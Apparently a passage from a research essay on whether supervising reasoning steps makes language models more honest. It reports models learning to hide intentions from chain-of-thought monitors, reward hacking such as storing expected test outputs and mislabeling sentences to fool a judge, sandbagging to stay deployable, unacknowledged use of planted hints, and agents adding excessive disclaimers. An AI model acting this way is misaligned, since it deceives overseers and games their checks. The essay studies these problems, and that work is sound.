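Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that the accident probably did little harm. Its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The tests make a large effect on the scores or monitorability unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a small effect on something the model rarely writes.

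For example, the model might mention a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 of every million training attempts, and the grader might mark down only those. (The review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while still having it. The monitorability score might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before. Comparing graders might not reveal the problem either. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly, which is enough to hide a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

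A tiny effect could matter because companies now do so much reinforcement learning. Redwood suspects that even a very small fraction of OpenAI's training exceeds the total in nearly all published experiments on how fast monitorability declines. OpenAI knows the amount but treats it as a trade secret.

The reviewer puts the chance that the accident taught the models to leave misaligned goals, or something similarly worrying, out of their reasoning at perhaps 3%. Even then, their reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do damage. The greater loss would be of evidence about the models' goals, and later models could learn the same omission if OpenAI trained them on these models' outputs. This assessment assumes that OpenAI's account is accurate. Redwood says that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

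### Pressure that spreads from the answer

Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough, because training on visible work can also change the reasoning, an effect researchers call spillover. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover has affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading has. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the accidental grading.

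Spillover could happen because a model doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its answer. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, believes Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into the reasoning text than OpenAI's do. He guesses the accidents aren't the main cause. Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where graders are supposed to look, and habits learned there may carry over to the reasoning.

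OpenAI lists other indirect pressures. Limiting the length of the reasoning rewards a model for writing less of it down. A model may also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to lead to low-scoring answers, even if nobody grades the thoughts themselves. In the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. This is reassuring about training at that scale, but OpenAI cautions that much longer training could still reduce monitorability.

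Some pressure on reasoning is hard to avoid, so developers might do better to choose it deliberately. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language so that people could follow it. The reward in *ReCode* favors working programs with better reasoning behind them, which a check of the program alone can't do. OpenAI found that light pressure on the reasoning can make models more capable and better behaved, but it still advises extreme caution because developers would find it hard to tell when a model had started hiding its intentions.

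The risk that a model will hide a plan to cheat probably depends on what the reward discourages. Rewarding reasoning that stays in one language or argues more clearly gives the model little reason to leave out such a plan, while penalizing any mention of the plan gives it a direct reason. A grader that scores reasoning for quality may also give lower scores to reasoning that admits cheating. Before using a grader to shape reasoning, a developer could test it on pairs of texts that differ only in such an admission and see whether the scores differ.

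## Whether step supervision makes models more honest

A model becomes less honest if it learns to leave a plan to cheat out of its reasoning, even if every step it writes is correct. Honesty also has several parts, and training can improve one without the others. An honest model admits uncertainty, gives the reasons its answer really depends on, and reports truthfully what it did. Similarly, an honest bookkeeper admits to being unsure which account a bill belongs in, gives the real reason for choosing one, and discloses having skipped the bank reconciliation.

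### Admitting uncertainty

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a question asks for someone's birthday, a random date has one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train models on such scores, or use them to choose among models, favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

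Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer is

*t* / (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows a model's expected score.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | With a 3-point penalty |
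|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

This is an outcome rule, since the grader needs only the final answer and an answer key. A developer can reward admissions of uncertainty without reading any steps. But the rule assumes the model can tell how likely it is to be right. A model that is right half the time when it seems 90% sure will keep guessing and losing points.

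Supervising steps may help models abstain when they are likely to be wrong. In the DeepMind study of grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues let their systems skip the questions on which the chosen solution had the lowest reward-model score. When a process reward model chose among the attempts of a model trained on human solutions, skipping 30% of the questions cut the error rate from 14.1% on all questions to 2.7% on those answered.

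On 1,000 questions, that means about 19 wrong answers instead of 141. The system also loses about 178 right answers, so its score would fall from 859 to 681 under right-or-wrong grading. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, its score would rise from 436 to about 624. It would have answered about 59% of the skipped questions correctly, well below the 75% above which answering raises the expected score under that penalty.

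Skipping 30% of the questions cut the error rate about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions, but only about threefold for the model trained on correct answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when sound steps and correct answers go together, though they say this needs more study. The fivefold gain appeared with either kind of reward model, so it seems to come from training the solver on human steps rather than from labeling steps for the reward model. A cutoff on another model's score determined which questions to skip, and the solver's output did not express uncertainty.

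*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for abstaining with checks on the steps. Its models answered questions by connecting facts from several documents, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. Before training, the researchers measured how often the model gave right and false answers. During training, the reward for a right answer equaled the original rate of false answers, the penalty for a false answer equaled the original rate of right answers, and wrongly declining to answer earned nothing. A model that started with 60% right and 20% false answers would earn 0.2 for a right answer and lose 0.6 for a false one, the same ratio as a 1-point reward and a 3-point penalty.

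A verifier also checked whether each step relied only on the evidence the question required. Unsupported steps received less credit in attempts that scored above average, and supported steps received less blame in attempts that scored below average. Compared with earlier methods that reward answers, the method cut false answers by 4.7 percentage points on average and raised right answers by 1.6 points. Because Gui and colleagues changed both the outcome reward and the treatment of steps, these figures don't show how much the step checks contributed.

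### Whether the reasons led to the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by planting a hint and checking whether its reasoning mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

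Outcome training raised these rates modestly before they leveled off, but it didn't make models disclose the shortcuts it rewarded. In tests where training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to match the hint. A judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

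| Source the hint gave for the answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The absolute rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Judging Young's cases by a different procedure raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

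Users who read only the final answer may also learn less about the hint than these rates suggest. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they recognized. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option and didn't ask for reasons.

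A step judge can't easily correct this. Suppose the professor in the hint is right, and a model adopts the professor's answer and then writes a derivation in which every step is correct. The solution doesn't add to trace error, and a step judge would give it full marks, even though the model would have given the same answer without the derivation.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model evaluates only the text, so it can score a plausible explanation highly even when the explanation played no part in the answer. The review also reports that, on the narrow test of whether a model admits to using hints, outcome training did better than training with reward models that evaluate the reasoning. That would make sense if those reward models score a tidy derivation higher than an admission such as "the professor thinks it's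 B." The result is also a reason to worry about grading private reasoning, even by accident.

### Sound steps and steps the model uses

Checking a model's reasoning steps during training can make them more accurate. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), small models first learned to analyze chess positions in a fixed format, stating each candidate move's chance of winning and the likely continuation. A program could then compare these claims with a strong chess engine's analysis. One version of the training rewarded only the final move, and the other also rewarded accurate claims. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

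| Training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chosen move had the highest stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Reward for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled the model's accuracy but made its explanations worse. More than a quarter of the time, the model then recommended a move other than the one it had rated best. Rewarding the claims as well fixed this without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in grade-school mathematics.

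Even so, the program checked whether the claims were accurate and consistent, and a model could pass both checks by choosing a move first and working out the figures afterward. Testing whether the reasoning affects the answer requires altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer early. Let *p*ₖ be the probability the model gives to its eventual answer after *k* tokens of reasoning, and *p*_T the probability after all of them. Their measure of causal importance is

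importance = average over all *k* of the distance between *p*ₖ and *p*_T

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The importance is zero if the model is 90% sure of its answer before it starts reasoning and stays 90% sure throughout, and high if the model settles on its answer only near the end.

Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency. They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if that model reached the same answer both times.

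They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only right answers. Importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. For 18 kinds, importance ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. On puzzles where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. The reasoning contributed little to the answers on those puzzles, and rewarding only the answer gave the model no incentive to use the reasoning.

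Learning from good steps raised both measures considerably. For eight kinds of puzzle on which both had been close to zero, the researchers had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. The small model learned to imitate these explanations, without the final answers, before the usual training on right answers. With 64 examples, importance ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without any. Sufficiency rose from under 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy also improved.

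This is the strongest evidence here that supervising steps can make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning. It comes from a small model that imitated good steps, so it doesn't show that scoring steps with a PRM would have the same effect. An answer can also depend on both the written reasoning and an undisclosed hint.

Yu and colleagues got improvements without the examples by adding importance or sufficiency to the reward, and accuracy stayed about the same. These rewards target whether the answer depends on the reasoning, which a check for correct steps misses. But a model could game them too. For example, it could raise its importance score by waiting until the last line to state a decision it had effectively already made. It could also repeat the question in its reasoning to make the reasoning look sufficient. To guard against this second trick, the researchers used a stricter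 test that removed paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning generally made the reasoning of models that handle both images and text less faithful to their answers. When training rewarded only correct answers that the reasoning supported, it favored easy strategies, such as following a correct caption supplied with the image. *RFEval* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. It found accuracy to be a poor measure of faithfulness, because a model can reason faithfully to a wrong answer or unfaithfully to a right one.

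Disclosing the behavior doesn't stop it either. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a small model learned to pass programming tests by storing the expected outputs in a table. After ordinary training, it wrote vaguely about debugging in its reasoning. Three training methods meant to make reasoning more faithful led it to mention the table more often, but it kept using the table and still failed many hidden tests. The more honest reasoning would at least make the cheating easier for a monitor to catch.

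### Reporting what it did

A developer can ask the model afterward what it did and reward an honest reply, instead of relying on its reasoning. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

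A reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line on which the model can turn itself in. They argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn the second reward, even if the judge is fallible. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Training then favors the trick. Afterward, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can easily verify it, so an admission might succeed 90% of the time. (The 90% is an illustration.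 The argument requires only that it exceed 50%.)

An experiment with a weak judge supports the argument. A model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until they covered nearly all the model's failures.

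OpenAI reports an average probability of 4.4% that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess, across tests designed to provoke bad behavior. As worded, this is a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess. If the model broke its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

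Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to admit that it had failed an objective because of the misbehavior. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model was told that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

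The method has other limits. It reports bad behavior but doesn't prevent it, and OpenAI has tested it only on a small scale. A confession covers the questions in its format, so it may not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In several tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced a model, the confession gave a monitor less information than the chain of thought did, though it helped in some tests. Confessions can also work for models that write no chain of thought.

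The argument for honesty also weakens as models get better at predicting what a judge will believe. An admission comes with evidence, but a report that nothing went wrong is about as hard to check as the work itself. If denials succeeded 95% of the time and admissions 90%, training would favor denials. A reward for honesty can also push models too far the other way, as it did when Anthropic's agents learned to add excessive disclaimers.

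### Paying managers to misreport

Firms created a similar problem by tying pay to forecasts. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) argues that a manager whose bonus depends on beating a budget has a strong incentive to understate what is possible when the budget is set. At one beverage company, a regional vice president of sales predicted low demand so that his target would be easy to beat. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season.

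When managers have a target, they also distort the results, as those at Heinz did. Managers at a heavy equipment manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to record the sales in time for their bonuses, then finished the machines in a Dutch warehouse at considerable cost.

Jensen would keep budgets for planning but take them out of the pay formula, so that pay rises linearly with performance. Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 machines. If the manager gets a $20,000 bonus for reaching a target based on the forecast, forecasting 80 makes the bonus easier to earn. If the manager instead gets $200 for each machine sold, 100 sales earn $20,000 whatever the forecast was, so the manager gains nothing by giving a false one.

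Confession training also separates the reward for a statement from the reward for performance, but it rewards honesty, while Jensen only removes the reward for lying. The separation is essential. Suppose a trick has already earned a model 1 point, and an honest confession would earn 0.9 on average and a denial 0.5. With separate rewards, confessing brings the total to 1.9 and denying to 1.5. If the developer took back the point whenever the model confessed, confessing would leave the model with only 0.9, less than the 1.5 for denying. A developer who uses confessions to find cheating will be tempted to take back the point.

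Jensen acknowledges that straight-line pay leaves one motive to lie. A manager who earns $200 per machine can still gain by reporting ten sales that never happened, and Jensen sees no solution except good controls and heavy penalties. Money may not be the only motive, since he cites research in which people misreported just to meet a goal, without being paid for it. His evidence is mainly cases, so it shows how targets encourage lying better than it shows how often they do.

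Neither OpenAI nor Jensen compared supervising steps with rewarding results, so their work doesn't show that step supervision makes reports more truthful. Step supervision would most likely help by giving judges evidence to check reports against. If a model reports that it checked every invoice, a judge with a log of the files it opened can find out whether it did.
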